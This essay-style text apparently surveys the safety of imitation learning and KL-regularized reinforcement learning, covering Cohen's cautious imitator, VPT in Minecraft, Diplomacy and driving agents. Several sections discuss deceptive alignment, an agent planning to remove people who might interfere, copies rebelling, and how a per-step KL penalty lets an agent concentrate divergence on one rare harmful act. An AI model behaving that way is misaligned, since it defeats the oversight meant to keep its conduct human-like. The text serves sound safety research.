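Suppose a window appears to confirm deleting a folder, and two models of the demonstrator are equally plausible. In the first, the demonstrator clicks "OK" 90 percent of the time and "Cancel" 10 percent. In the second, the figures are 20 and 80 percent. An imitator that averaged the models would click "OK" 55 percent of the time. The cautious imitator clicks "OK" 20 percent of the time and "Cancel" 10 percent, and asks for help the other 70 percent.

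As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those the imitator considers, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the demonstrator is to choose it, so it never does anything on its own that the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model always stays among those considered with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. They also prove that the imitator asks for help less often over time, though it may never stop asking.

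Their example is an imaginary travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, she answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a "yes" to each question with a probability of one third, two thirds or one, which makes 3¹² = 531,441 possible models. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't match these probabilities. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run. Clients need a recommendation in three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 percent of the recommendations.

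The strongest result concerns rare events. Suppose a bad event has a probability of P over t steps when the demonstrator makes every choice. The probability that it happens with the imitator in charge, while the true model stays among those taken seriously, is at most

t²s / [log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3))]³, where x = t²s/(27P) and s = |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12).

Here |A| is the number of available actions. The result requires that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. The bound approaches zero as P approaches zero.

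The bound is higher than P because asking for help can make an action more likely overall. If the second model in the folder example is right, the demonstrator clicks "OK" 20 percent of the time. The imitator also clicks it 20 percent of the time without asking for help. It asks for help another 70 percent of the time, and the demonstrator then clicks "OK" in 20 percent of those cases. This adds 14 percentage points, for a total of 34 percent. Such increases can multiply over many steps.

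The bound also falls extremely slowly as P shrinks. In the restaurant example, Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound drops below 1 only when P has about 27 billion billion zeros after the decimal point. The theorem shows that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but it gives no useful estimate of how often a real agent would do harm.

The proofs also require the true model to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. No one knows how to build a practical version either. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the list, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

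An agent trained on archived video cannot ask the demonstrator what to do. Developers could have a contractor answer its questions instead, which is easier when the agent can pause, such as before deleting a folder, than when it is fighting a zombie in Minecraft. VPT's policy cannot ask for help. It always chooses an action, and it gives every key combination at least a tiny probability.

### People do harmful things

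An imitator of people who cause harm will cause harm too. The theorem allows this because it limits only events that are unlikely when the demonstrator is in charge. Commenters on Cohen's post added that even well-meaning people may not act safely in extreme or unusual circumstances. Part of Cohen's answer was to choose demonstrators for the house who are happy and earnestly try to follow instructions.

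Developers who collect web videos have much less control over whom the agent imitates. They can remove videos of obvious misconduct, but carelessness is harder to filter out, especially when it looks like ordinary work.

Errors in the inferred actions can also make people seem less careful than they were. Suppose 60 percent of people click "OK" on a warning and 40 percent press the Escape key to cancel. Lu and colleagues measured detection rates of 76 percent for clicks and 8 percent for single key presses. At those rates, their action detector would find the "OK" in 45.6 percent of all cases and the Escape in 3.2 percent. About 93 percent of the labeled responses would then be "OK", and a policy trained on them would click "OK" far more often than the people did. Any limit that imitation places on an agent's conduct therefore depends on the labels, which may differ from what people did.

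### Predicting people may take more than human ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what people write can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can make a list that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes, just by multiplying. Predicting the primes from their product requires factoring, which is extremely hard for large numbers. A predictor also has to work out which mistakes a particular person will make, even though that person makes them without trying. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays someone else's errors correctly without being equally prone to error herself.

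Some readers objected that we can't infer what kind of mind a network will develop from how demanding its training task is. Yudkowsky confirmed a narrower reading, that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, so the system won't necessarily stop at human competence. Byrnes finds the post more pessimistic than his own view and doesn't accept its argument.

The same reasoning applies to video. Some Minecraft players look up where the diamonds are before they start digging. A policy that predicted their every turn would have to work out from the landscape where the diamonds were, which no ordinary player can do. VPT's policy was nowhere near able to do this, but training would reward any progress toward it.

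Imitating people doesn't necessarily limit an agent's skill, because the agent may have abilities it doesn't show. A policy that could locate diamonds would still dig in the wrong places when imitating a player who didn't know where they were. This hidden ability becomes a concern for the agent's conduct if later training rewards the agent for using it.

### The same action for a different reason

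People's actions don't fully reveal their reasons, and an imitator that learns the wrong reason may act differently from people in a new situation. David Krueger, whose argument Cohen and Hutter discuss, suggested that "achieve this goal as well as possible" might be simpler for a network to learn than "achieve this goal as a person would". A network that learned the simpler goal would plan better than people do, and might try to remove anyone who could interfere.

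Cohen replies that the recordings rule this out. If the demonstrators had been planning that way, they would have tried to take over the world, and they didn't. Krueger calls this a very good argument but points out that neural networks don't weigh every hypothesis as an ideal Bayesian predictor would. A network might first learn to plan in general and only later learn the limits people put on their planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter respond that a model would have to be oddly complicated to plan like a person in most situations and without limits in a few.

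They also discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that part of a network has its own goal and imitates people only until training ends. They give two reasons to doubt it. First, that part would never have observed its outputs changing the outside world, so it would have no reason to believe they could. Second, while it waited, it would only approve predictions made elsewhere in the network, so training would probably replace it with something simpler or more useful. They admit the second reason isn't conclusive.

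The first reason fits behavioral cloning from video well. The recorded frames stay the same whatever the policy predicts, so the policy never observes the results of its own actions during training. In RL, each action affects what the agent observes next.

Video contains less information about people's reasons than text does. A written message might explain that someone kept a folder because it held the only copy of a colleague's photographs, while a screen recording of the same decision may show only a pause and a click on "Cancel". A policy trained on the recording can learn to click "Cancel" in windows that look similar but still click "OK" when the same request appears in an unfamiliar design. Narrated tutorials contain some explanations, but even Lu and colleagues' agent learned from GPT-5's reasoning instead of the presenter's.

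### Running faster, longer and in many copies

Cohen's plan depends on speed and numbers, but these also put the agent in situations that its demonstrators never faced. Suppose a payment page takes two seconds to load, which is 60 frames in a recording made at 30 frames a second. An agent that runs ten times as fast sees 600 unchanged frames. In the recordings, a person who saw that many unchanged frames had waited 20 seconds and might well have clicked "Pay" again. The agent could imitate that second click and pay twice.

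Rare behavior becomes common when many copies of an agent run at once. If each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful action at every step, 10,000 copies taking twenty steps a second will produce about 17 harmful actions a day. A large group of people also makes rare mistakes, but the mistakes differ from person to person, while copies of one network are likely to fail on the same web page at the same time.

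Cohen argues that the operators would stay in control and could give the copies incentives to cooperate. If the tasks were manageable and everyone was fairly happy, a copy would have to be very unlike a person to organize a rebellion. He also expects moderate errors in the copies' values to be tolerable, because only an extreme error would produce a copy with no concern for human life. These replies address deliberate rebellion, but not the second payment. They also assume that the copies have values and respond to incentives much as people do, which is hard to establish for a policy that learned only to predict key presses.

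### Is imitation powerful enough?

A safe method does little good if developers abandon it for a more powerful one. In a reply to *Against Mimicry*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Cohen takes part of Christiano's complaint to be that developers want a system that solves the task rather than one that copies how people do it. Cohen responds that this amounts to wishing for a safe superhuman AI, and he agrees that a more capable method would be better if someone could show it was safe.

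A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* objected that imitation is less efficient than reinforcement learning (RL), because an imitator has to model people's irrelevant habits and errors, while an RL agent needs to learn only what its task requires. The commenter noted that RL agents had reached human-level play in multiplayer games before imitators had. Cohen agreed about chess and, to a lesser extent, driving, but argued that an RL agent would also need a good model of human strategy to take over the world.

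Minecraft provides evidence on both sides of this question. RL from scratch never learned to collect logs reliably with a mouse and keyboard, so imitation was the easier way to start. But VPT's cloned policy still fell far short of the human contractors, so developers had reason to train it further.

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that imitation has a deeper limit. People's brains change as they learn from their work, but a network with fixed weights has to imitate the results of that learning without changing in the same way. In Minecraft, it might be able to imitate both a player who has never built a complicated machine and one who has practiced for a month, but not get from the first stage to the second in a domain its training data doesn't cover.

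Byrnes proposes a test in which researchers remove all linear algebra from a language model's training data and then give the finished model a textbook on the subject. He predicts that the model couldn't develop the ideas further, though nobody has run the experiment. One commenter replied that a model can write notes for itself and build on them, and that RL could teach it to write more useful ones. Byrnes doubts that notes help a network that can't understand them. If developers instead keep updating the weights, he says, the new learning comes from the updating procedure, not from imitation.

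He therefore expects developers to turn to consequentialism, by changing language models or replacing them, because an AI that can invent new fields as people do would be enormously valuable. Cohen had also acknowledged that someone would have to persuade every serious AI laboratory to stick to imitation. Developers who add RL to a cloned policy can no longer rely on Cohen and Hutter's argument alone, because the training no longer aims only to make the agent indistinguishable from a person.

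## How does reinforcement learning build on the prior without erasing it?

A cloned policy gives reinforcement learning (RL) a good start, but the reward doesn't protect skills that haven't yet helped the agent get it. While an agent practices collecting logs, the changes to its network may ruin its ability to use a furnace, which it will need much later. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is to penalize the agent for diverging from the pretrained policy.

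### The two directions of the penalty

With this charge, called a KL penalty, training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL,

where KL is the divergence between the pretrained policy π₀ and the new policy π, and the coefficient β sets its price. The divergence depends on which policy comes first:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π₀(a)]

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(a) log [π₀(a) / π(a)]

Both sums run over all actions a. KL(π ‖ π₀) weights each action by how often the new policy takes it, and KL(π₀ ‖ π) by how often the pretrained policy takes it.

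Suppose an agent carrying iron ore stands at a furnace. Under the pretrained policy, it walks away 99 percent of the time and smelts the ore 1 percent of the time. Smelting earns one point, walking away earns nothing, and β is 0.2.

If the developers penalize KL(π ‖ π₀), the best policy gives each action a weight of π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β), where r(a) is its reward. Walking away has a weight of 0.99 and smelting 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.48, so the agent smelts 60 percent of the time. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) gives the same formula for longer tasks, but replaces r(a) with the total reward the agent can expect after the action, minus future penalties.

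If the developers penalize KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead, the agent smelts with the probability q that maximizes q + 0.2 × [0.99 log(1 − q) + 0.01 log q]. Setting the derivative to zero gives q² − 0.8q − 0.002 = 0, so q is about 0.80. Repeating the calculation for other starting probabilities shows how differently the two penalties behave.

| How often the pretrained policy smelts | After RL with KL(π ‖ π₀) | After RL with KL(π₀ ‖ π) |
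|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 60% | 80% |
| One time in a million | 0.015% | 80% |
| Never | Never | 80% |

With a KL(π ‖ π₀) penalty, an action that the pretrained policy π₀ never takes stays at zero probability, however much reward it would earn. KL(π₀ ‖ π) penalizes such an action only indirectly, because raising its probability lowers the probability of other actions.

KL(π₀ ‖ π) penalizes dropping an old action more heavily than KL(π ‖ π₀) does. The penalty grows without limit as the new probability of that action approaches zero. With KL(π ‖ π₀), entirely dropping an action that the pretrained policy took 1 percent of the time adds only about 0.01 to the divergence.

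Baker and colleagues put the pretrained policy first in VPT's KL penalty, so the penalty preserves old skills more than it restricts new behavior. This suited their aim of preventing forgetting. They credit the idea to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). AlphaStar's developers first cloned human play from logged games and then improved on it with RL, and VPT followed the same order.

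### From logs to diamonds

Baker and colleagues gave their agent ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe in a new world, a task that usually takes a proficient player more than twenty. To save computation, they used a policy with 248 million parameters, about half the size of their largest. The agent earned points for the items a player would normally collect along the way.

| Stage | Items | Points |
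|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | Logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace | Up to 1 for each kind of item |
| Coal | Coal, torches | Up to 2 for each kind |
| Iron | Iron ore, iron ingots, iron pickaxe | Up to 4 for each kind |
| Diamond | Diamonds, diamond pickaxe | 8/3 per diamond and 8 per pickaxe, without limit |

The agent earns 24 points for collecting a complete set of the items that come before diamonds. Items needed in bulk earn little individually. For example, each of the first eight logs earns an eighth of a point, and further logs earn nothing. Without these limits, the agent might keep making planks and neglect the one crafting table it needs.

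The rewards could still mislead the agent. The fastest way to collect cobblestone after making a wooden pickaxe is to dig straight down, but this leaves behind the crafting table that the agent needs to make a stone pickaxe.

Training took six days on 80 GPUs and nearly 57,000 CPUs. In that time, the agent played about 1.4 million ten-minute games, or almost 27 years of Minecraft. Baker and colleagues compared four setups.

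| Starting policy | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost no reward |
| Cloned from all the web videos | Yes | About 13 points; iron ore and furnaces, but no smelting |
| Cloned further on early-game videos | Yes | About 25 points; some diamond pickaxes |
| Cloned further on early-game videos | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 percent of games, found diamonds in almost 20 percent, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. People given the same goal completed these three steps in 57, 15 and 12 percent of games. The agent was at least as good as people at finding diamonds but much worse at the final step. After finding diamonds, people made the diamond pickaxe in about four fifths of games, and the agent in about an eighth. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds, so the agent may often have found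 too few before time ran out.

The agent that started from the general web-video policy learned to build furnaces but not to use them. Baker and colleagues suggest that its initial probability of smelting iron was too low, even when it had all the materials. Further behavioral cloning on early-game videos gave reinforcement learning a better starting policy.

In preliminary runs, the house-building policy was the most skilled starting point and could already make stone tools. It earned reward faster at first, but after 800,000 games, the early-game policy did better and showed signs of learning to smelt iron.

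The agent without a KL penalty stopped making progress after about 100,000 games. It learned to collect only the four kinds of item that its starting policy could obtain. Baker and colleagues think it forgot how to do the later steps while it practiced the earlier ones.

This comparison has some weaknesses. Each result comes from a single training run, and the run without the penalty used a learning rate about a seventh as high, the best of five the researchers tried. At the same rate as the run with the penalty, the agent without it didn't even learn to collect logs. The researchers suspect that the penalty also prevents overly large changes early in training, when the agent's estimates of future reward are still poor, so part of its benefit may come from making training more stable.

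The penalty also affects how the agent explores. RL developers often add a bonus for unpredictable behavior, so that an agent tries many actions when it can't tell which is best. Baker and colleagues replaced this bonus with the KL penalty. When no action seems better than the others, their agent does what players tend to do instead of pressing keys at random. This is especially useful late in the game, since people often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe.

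### Letting the penalty fade

Baker and colleagues found that a high coefficient kept the agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a low one failed to protect its skills. They therefore started the coefficient at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, which reduced it to about 0.027.

In the furnace example, lowering the coefficient this far raises the probability of smelting from 80 to 97 percent. Real training also rescales the rewards, so the example doesn't predict how strongly VPT's penalty acted. But it illustrates the intention to protect skills early on and let the reward outweigh the penalty in the end, however far that took the agent from the pretrained policy.

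A strong, permanent penalty makes more sense if the demonstrators are already good at the task. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves how much practice it can save. The method clones an expert from N recorded games and then runs RL with a penalty on KL(π ‖ π_clone), added up over all the steps the new policy takes. The number of practice games needed to come within ε of the best possible reward is at most of order

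C / (ε²N),

where C depends on the size of the task, and logarithmic factors are left out. The corresponding bound for RL without demonstrations isn't divided by N. With ten times as many demonstrations, the agent needs about a tenth as much practice.

More recordings allow a stronger penalty. The clone's divergence from the expert shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so a policy that played exactly like the expert would incur a penalty of order β/N. Developers can therefore raise β in proportion to N without penalizing expert play too heavily. A stronger penalty reduces the practice needed, which is of order 1/(βε). Choosing β in proportion to εN gives the bound above.

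The theorem assumes that the expert is close to optimal, and it covers only tasks with a finite number of situations or a simple linear structure. Most players in VPT's videos were probably not trying to make a diamond pickaxe in ten minutes. A strong, permanent penalty would have kept the agent close to whatever they were doing instead.

### Skills the agent has not reached yet

In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied why an agent loses skills before it can use them. They divided a task into early situations and later ones that the agent reaches only after handling the early ones well. The agent uses the same network weights in both, so training on the early situations can change what it would do in the later ones. Until it reaches those, it receives no reward that could correct the damage.

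In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to do four jobs in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt, and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy could already do the last two, but it forgot them while learning the first two by RL. Overall, it did about as well as an agent trained from scratch. Its success rate at pushing the object around the wall fell to zero after 100,000 steps, even though it still gave some of the correct actions a high probability. It eventually relearned that job, but with a different policy.

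Wołczyk and colleagues tested two ways of applying a penalty on KL(π₀ ‖ π). Kickstarting applies it in the situations the agent meets during RL. The other method applies it in stored situations from pretraining, so the agent keeps rehearsing its old skills even when it can't yet reach the situations that require them.

With rehearsal, the robot completed all four jobs 80 percent of the time. Kickstarting failed completely because the pretrained policy had never learned the first two jobs, and kickstarting's penalty kept the new policy close to the pretrained policy's useless behavior on them.

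Kickstarting worked better in NetHack, a game in which players explore a randomly generated dungeon. The pretrained policy had learned from 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based program. It scored about 5,000 points and rarely got past the first level. RL without protection lowered its score, while kickstarting raised it to more than 10,000 points, and rehearsal came second. Here, the pretrained policy could already play somewhat from the beginning, so keeping the agent close to it was useful.

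But kickstarting poorly preserved the ability to solve Sokoban levels, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent didn't reach these levels early in RL, so the penalty was never applied there. Rehearsal included them from the start. Solving them earns no immediate points but gives the player access to equipment that is very useful later.

Baker and colleagues don't describe a store of recorded situations for their penalty, so the penalty probably works like kickstarting. Early in training, it would have helped preserve the pretrained policy's behavior near trees but not at furnaces. This could be another reason the agent that started from the general web-video policy never learned to smelt.

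Developers who pretrain on video can add rehearsal without collecting more action labels. They already have thousands of hours of footage from later parts of the game, and the pretrained policy can supply the action probabilities to preserve.

Rehearsal would require choosing what to rehearse, though. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that protecting a poor policy can stop it from improving, and that it may be hard to tell which situations are worth protecting. They didn't test networks with more than a billion parameters.

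### When RL forgets less than further cloning

Other kinds of training besides RL can also erase skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which for an agent means further behavioral cloning. They trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can in simulation. They then tested skills unrelated to the new task, such as opening and closing drawers in the robot's case.

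The RL runs had no KL penalty and rewarded only success. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by RL kept more of their old skills.

RL builds on the prior because it learns from the model's own attempts. Suppose an agent can reach iron ore by exploring a cave or by digging down. The pretrained policy π₀ succeeds through a cave in 9 percent of attempts and by digging in 1 percent, and otherwise fails. RL makes both successful methods more common. Of all the policies π that always succeed, the one that diverges least from the pretrained policy, as measured by KL(π ‖ π₀), keeps the same ratio, using caves 90 percent of the time and digging 10 percent.

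Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a success-or-failure reward converges to this closest solution. Cloning a demonstrator who always digs would make the agent dig every time, doubling the divergence, from log 10 to log 100.

To test whether this divergence predicts forgetting, they trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognize items of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone. KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured only on the digits, explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The reverse divergence explained 93 percent, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 71 percent.

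This could be a warning sign for developers of behavior priors, who can't list every skill a policy has learned from 70,000 hours of video. They could measure the divergence on the new task without testing all the old ones.

Supervised training can cause even less forgetting than RL, as it did when Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on labels designed to stay as close as possible to its original choices. This may help explain why the early-game policy was eventually a better starting point for VPT than the house-building policy. The early-game videos were already part of the web collection, so cloning them may have changed the policy less, and erased less, than cloning the contractors' recordings. Baker and colleagues didn't measure this.

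Shenfeld and colleagues compare RL with supervised training and don't claim that RL never forgets, so VPT's failed run without a penalty doesn't contradict their results. Their language models also gave short answers and could earn the reward on the first attempt, while VPT's agent had to take thousands of actions before it could use a furnace, and it could lose that skill while learning to collect wood. The robot evidence is limited to one simulated task, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models or why a larger divergence causes more forgetting.

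### Later agents in Minecraft

Researchers have since used RL to improve many Minecraft skills at once. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) automatically generated about 100,000 tasks. In each task, the agent receives a picture of the scene from another viewpoint, with the target marked, and has to find the target and approach, break, use or hunt it. If the target is out of sight at first, the agent has to work out where it is from landmarks in the picture.

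RL raised the average success rate from 7 to 28 percent. In archery, the success rate rose from less than 1 percent to 28 percent. Cai and colleagues take the archery result as a sign that RL can bring out abilities the pretrained policy rarely shows. Policies without pretraining failed. Without a KL penalty, the agent's performance collapsed later in training.

Some other methods penalize KL(π ‖ π₀), the reverse of the order VPT uses. Skill can improve greatly with either order, but none of these experiments compared the two on the same Minecraft agent.

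Cai and colleagues also looked for signs of forgetting inside the network. During pretraining, the network had learned to predict whether the target was visible and where it was on the screen. RL didn't train these predictions, but they became only slightly less accurate, so the network evidently kept much of what it knew about scenes. This doesn't show whether the agent could still do everything else it had learned from people.

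The improvement partly carried over outside Minecraft. The researchers connected the same policy to a small wheeled robot and report that RL improved its success at finding a ball by up to 41 percent. The robot still hit obstacles and often failed when the ball was farther away.

RL can also make an agent's choices too uniform to learn from. In *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a vision-language Minecraft agent that can choose between high-level commands and basic mouse and keyboard actions. They first trained it by RL on single decisions, with a penalty on KL(π ‖ π₀). The agent became accurate, but it settled so firmly on certain kinds of command that it no longer explored enough to do well in longer tasks.

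He and colleagues dealt with this by returning to supervised training. They replaced commands in the recorded examples with ones the trained agent preferred, wherever the effect was the same, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. This kept the useful preferences and gave the next round of RL a better starting point. That round used 30 tasks. They then tested the agent on more than 800 tasks and report that it outperformed agents limited to one kind of command.

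Policies pretrained on latent actions can also be trained with RL. Schmidt and Jiang did this with LAPO, training only the policy's last layers. Leaving the earlier layers unchanged preserves the information they extract from the screen, but the last layers can still learn to turn it into entirely different actions.

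## Does a KL penalty keep the agent's conduct human-like?

Baker and colleagues penalized VPT's agent for diverging from the cloned policy so that it would keep its skills, and they gradually reduced the penalty during training. Developers who want an agent to keep behaving like a person could leave the penalty in place instead. In strategy games and simulated driving, agents with a lasting penalty have performed well and still resembled people. But the penalty only keeps an agent close to a model of people, and that model may give some probability to actions no person would take.

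### Strategy games

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested the penalty without RL. It added search, which looks several moves ahead before choosing, to networks trained to imitate people. The search weighs how good each move looks against how far its choices depart from the network's.

In chess, Maia alone predicted 53.2 percent of moves by players rated around 1900. Adding search with a moderate penalty raised this to 54.3 percent, while search with a weak penalty lowered it to 52.4. In Go, search at its best setting raised the accuracy of a network trained on professional games from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. The searching programs also won more than 85 percent of their games against the networks alone. Search may improve prediction because people look ahead too. The gain in accuracy was larger for stronger players, who probably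 plan more deeply.

Jacob and colleagues also studied Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of a map of Europe and need one another's help to succeed. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they cooperate only through their moves. With a fairly strong penalty, search predicted human moves as accurately as the cloned network did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much weaker penalty, it still beat search without a penalty by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in accuracy.

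Two earlier Diplomacy agents trained by RL without a KL penalty predicted human moves poorly. The one trained from scratch got 29.1 percent right, and the one that started as a model that imitated human players got 37.8 percent. Starting from imitation therefore wasn't enough to keep an agent human-like.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the penalty into RL itself. They penalized KL(new policy ‖ human clone) and varied the penalty's strength at random, so the agent practiced against some players that stuck closely to human habits and others that put more weight on winning.

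Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people. The two versions averaged 27 and 26 percent of the points, while an even split would give each player about 14 percent. DORA, an agent trained without human data, averaged 13 percent. The standard errors are three or four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best human players.

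Bakhtin and colleagues measured how closely the trained networks matched human play by checking how often they predicted the moves in about 630 other human games. The version of Diplodocus with the stronger penalty maintained high accuracy while its score improved. The agents without a penalty, including one that had begun as a clone, drifted away from human play during training.

This accuracy is for the network alone, without search. In the tournament, after the first turn, the agent searched with a KL penalty one hundredth as strong as the weakest one used to train this version. The agent people played against was therefore probably less human-like than the network alone.

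### Driving with half an hour of human data

Drivers also depend on shared habits. Simulated cars trained by RL among copies of themselves, with a reward only for reaching a destination, have no incentive to drive on one side of the road rather than the other or to leave a comfortable gap.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, added a small penalty for diverging from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. The recordings gave the cars' positions but not the drivers' control inputs, so the researchers inferred steering and acceleration by inverse dynamics, using a simple physical model of a car instead of a trained network.

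The penalty reduced the agents' average distance from the human drivers' recorded paths from 1.32 to 0.54, and the share of cars that reached their goal fell by only about one percentage point. When a single agent drove among recordings of human traffic in unfamiliar scenes, it collided 14.7 percent of the time when trained with the penalty and 27.3 percent when trained without it. The cloned policy reached its goal less than half the time in such scenes, and RL corrected many of its mistakes.

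In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 billion steps of practice, about 60 years of driving. The agent earned a point for reaching its goal and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. The table compares the agent with SMART, an imitation model that learned from 52 days of recordings. A higher realism score means the driving was statistically closer to people's.

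| Agent | Trips completed safely among recorded traffic | At-fault collisions | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL without a penalty | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| RL with a penalty, 30 minutes of human data | 96.8% | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| SMART | 65.4% | 1.6% | 0.755 |

The KL penalty made the agent safer and more human-like, though the agent left the road slightly more often (1.4 percent of the time instead of 0.6). SMART was the most realistic but completed far fewer trips. More human data didn't raise the penalized agent's realism above 0.725, which Cornelisse and colleagues attribute to the limited quality of the cloned policy.

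Without a KL penalty, the agents hurried, finishing in 38 steps on average, because RL usually gives less weight to later rewards. With the penalty, they took 64 steps, kept a greater distance from other cars and gave way at intersections. The share of collisions at more than 15 miles an hour also fell, from 23.3 to 2.0 percent.

All of this took place in simulation, mostly among recorded cars that couldn't react to the agent. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the agents with the KL penalty caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 percent of the time.

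In Diplomacy and in traffic, behaving like a person helps an agent get its reward, since other players cooperate with agents whose moves are familiar and other drivers expect familiar maneuvers. In many other tasks, human-like behavior doesn't help. For example, an agent that earns points for collecting logs gets no extra points for collecting them the way a person would.

### Training a game agent on preferences

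*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) began with a setup much like VPT's. The researchers cloned a policy from 9,875 hours of *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game, using screen images and the players' recorded controller inputs. Each match starts on an island with three jump pads that launch players toward the main battlefield. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the same pad.

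The cloned policy reached a pad in 56 percent of attempts and favored the middle one, as the players did. Further cloning on 300 successful runs raised the success rate to 89 percent and spread the agent's arrivals more evenly over the three pads. Jelley and colleagues then ranked the agent's attempts with a simple rule that put the desired pad first and broke ties in favor of faster runs. They trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it for RL.

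After about a day's worth of play, the agent reliably reached the left pad. It reached the right pad only about 40 percent of the time until the researchers added another round of cloning on its best-ranked attempts. The right pad was harder because only 1 percent of the earlier successful runs to it had begun at the starting points on the right-hand side, so from those points the agent rarely did anything that RL could reward.

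The researchers also tried a KL penalty and found it unnecessary, probably because they trained only the network's last layer. Their success therefore isn't evidence that the penalty works or that the agent's conduct stayed human-like. The training was meant to make the agent always pick one pad, which makes it less like the players as a group. It could still run to that pad as a player would, but the researchers judged it by where it ended up, and their preference for faster runs may have encouraged it to hurry like the cars trained without the penalty.

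It is also unclear how much human-likeness VPT and the Minecraft agent from Cai and colleagues kept after RL. Both agents act from pixels, and their main results after RL are success rates, which don't measure how human-like the agents were before or after it.

### Small divergences add up

A KL penalty that looks strict at each step can allow a large divergence over a whole task. Suppose a policy chooses between left and right with equal probability. Changing the probabilities to 52.2 and 47.8 percent gives a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), and nobody watching would notice. The divergence over a whole game is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A ten-minute game of Minecraft has 12,000 steps, so 0.001 nats a step adds up to 12 nats.

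The agent doesn't have to spread this total evenly. It can imitate the prior almost perfectly for most of the game and spend nearly everything on one decision. Suppose an event has probability p under the prior and the agent raises it to q. The total KL(new policy ‖ prior) must then be at least

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The table gives the highest q that each total allows for an event with a prior probability of one in a billion, assuming the agent's own actions determine whether the event happens.

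| Total budget | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 0.08 nats (80 steps at 0.001) | 0.6% |
| 1 nat | 6% |
| 10 nats | 52% |
| 12 nats (12,000 steps at 0.001) | 61% |
| 20 nats | 97% |

A limit on the average divergence per step allows more total divergence the longer the agent runs. An 80-step driving scene is therefore a much easier test of the penalty than a long game or a day of computer work.

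The table also puts the agent's policy first in the KL divergence, which restricts new behavior more. VPT and both driving studies put the human policy first, and in that order, raising the event's probability from one in a billion to 52 percent gives a divergence of only about 0.7 nats.

Most developers penalize KL divergence instead of limiting it. If the penalty is 0.2 points per nat, the agent loses 2 points for a strategy that diverges by 10 nats, so it still gains if the strategy earns more than 2 extra points. Cohen and colleagues had this problem when they tried a fixed penalty rate per step on a language model. Once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the penalty no longer mattered, and at a higher rate the agent never learned anything. They had to redesign the policy so that its total divergence couldn't exceed a fixed limit.

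### Why an imitator can't rule out simple acts

Even with a tight KL limit, how human-like the agent stays depends on how well the cloned policy models people. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the clone takes it 1 percent of the time but otherwise matches them. KL(people ‖ clone) is then only about 0.01, a good result for behavioral cloning. An agent that copies the clone exactly incurs no penalty, but KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite because the agent sometimes takes an action that people never take.

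VPT's early cloned policy stood idle far more often than people do, so a KL penalty based on it would have discouraged an agent from moving as often as people do.

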